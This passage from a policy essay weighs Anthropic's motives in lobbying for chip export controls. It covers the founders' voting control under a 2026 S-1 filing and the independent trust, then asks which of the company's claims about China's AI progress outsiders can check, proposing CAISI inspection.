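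The evidence on that charge is mixed. Amodei is asking the government for a veto over his own products, which counts against the idea that he wants unchecked power. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company run by its seven founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, though Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The founders' voting majority will make it hard for ordinary shareholders to push Anthropic into recklessness, or to stop the founders if they choose it themselves.

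### Where motive still matters

The case for chip controls depends on whether a shortage of chips slows Chinese laboratories and on what Beijing would do with better AI. Anyone can examine those questions without knowing what Amodei wants, and the case could be right even if Anthropic profits from the controls. Likewise, Huang's argument against new rules could be right even though it would help him sell chips.

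Motive matters more when a company makes a claim people cannot check. Anthropic's estimate of the American lead is a mild example. CAISI's and Epoch AI's figures support the estimate for released models, but nobody outside the companies can check it for unreleased ones. Anthropic gains from making China look close when it asks Washington for tighter controls, and from making itself look far ahead when it sells shares.

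Officials have less evidence for judging Anthropic's claims about how much Chinese progress depends on copying, or which laboratory was behind a network of fake accounts, because Anthropic holds most of it. Anthropic would also benefit from the laws it asks for. Claims in the securities filing deserve somewhat more trust, because investors can sue over false statements there, while nobody can sue over a policy paper. Anthropic could make its other claims more credible by letting CAISI, which already tests Chinese models, inspect its account records and compare the Chinese models with Anthropic's unreleased ones.
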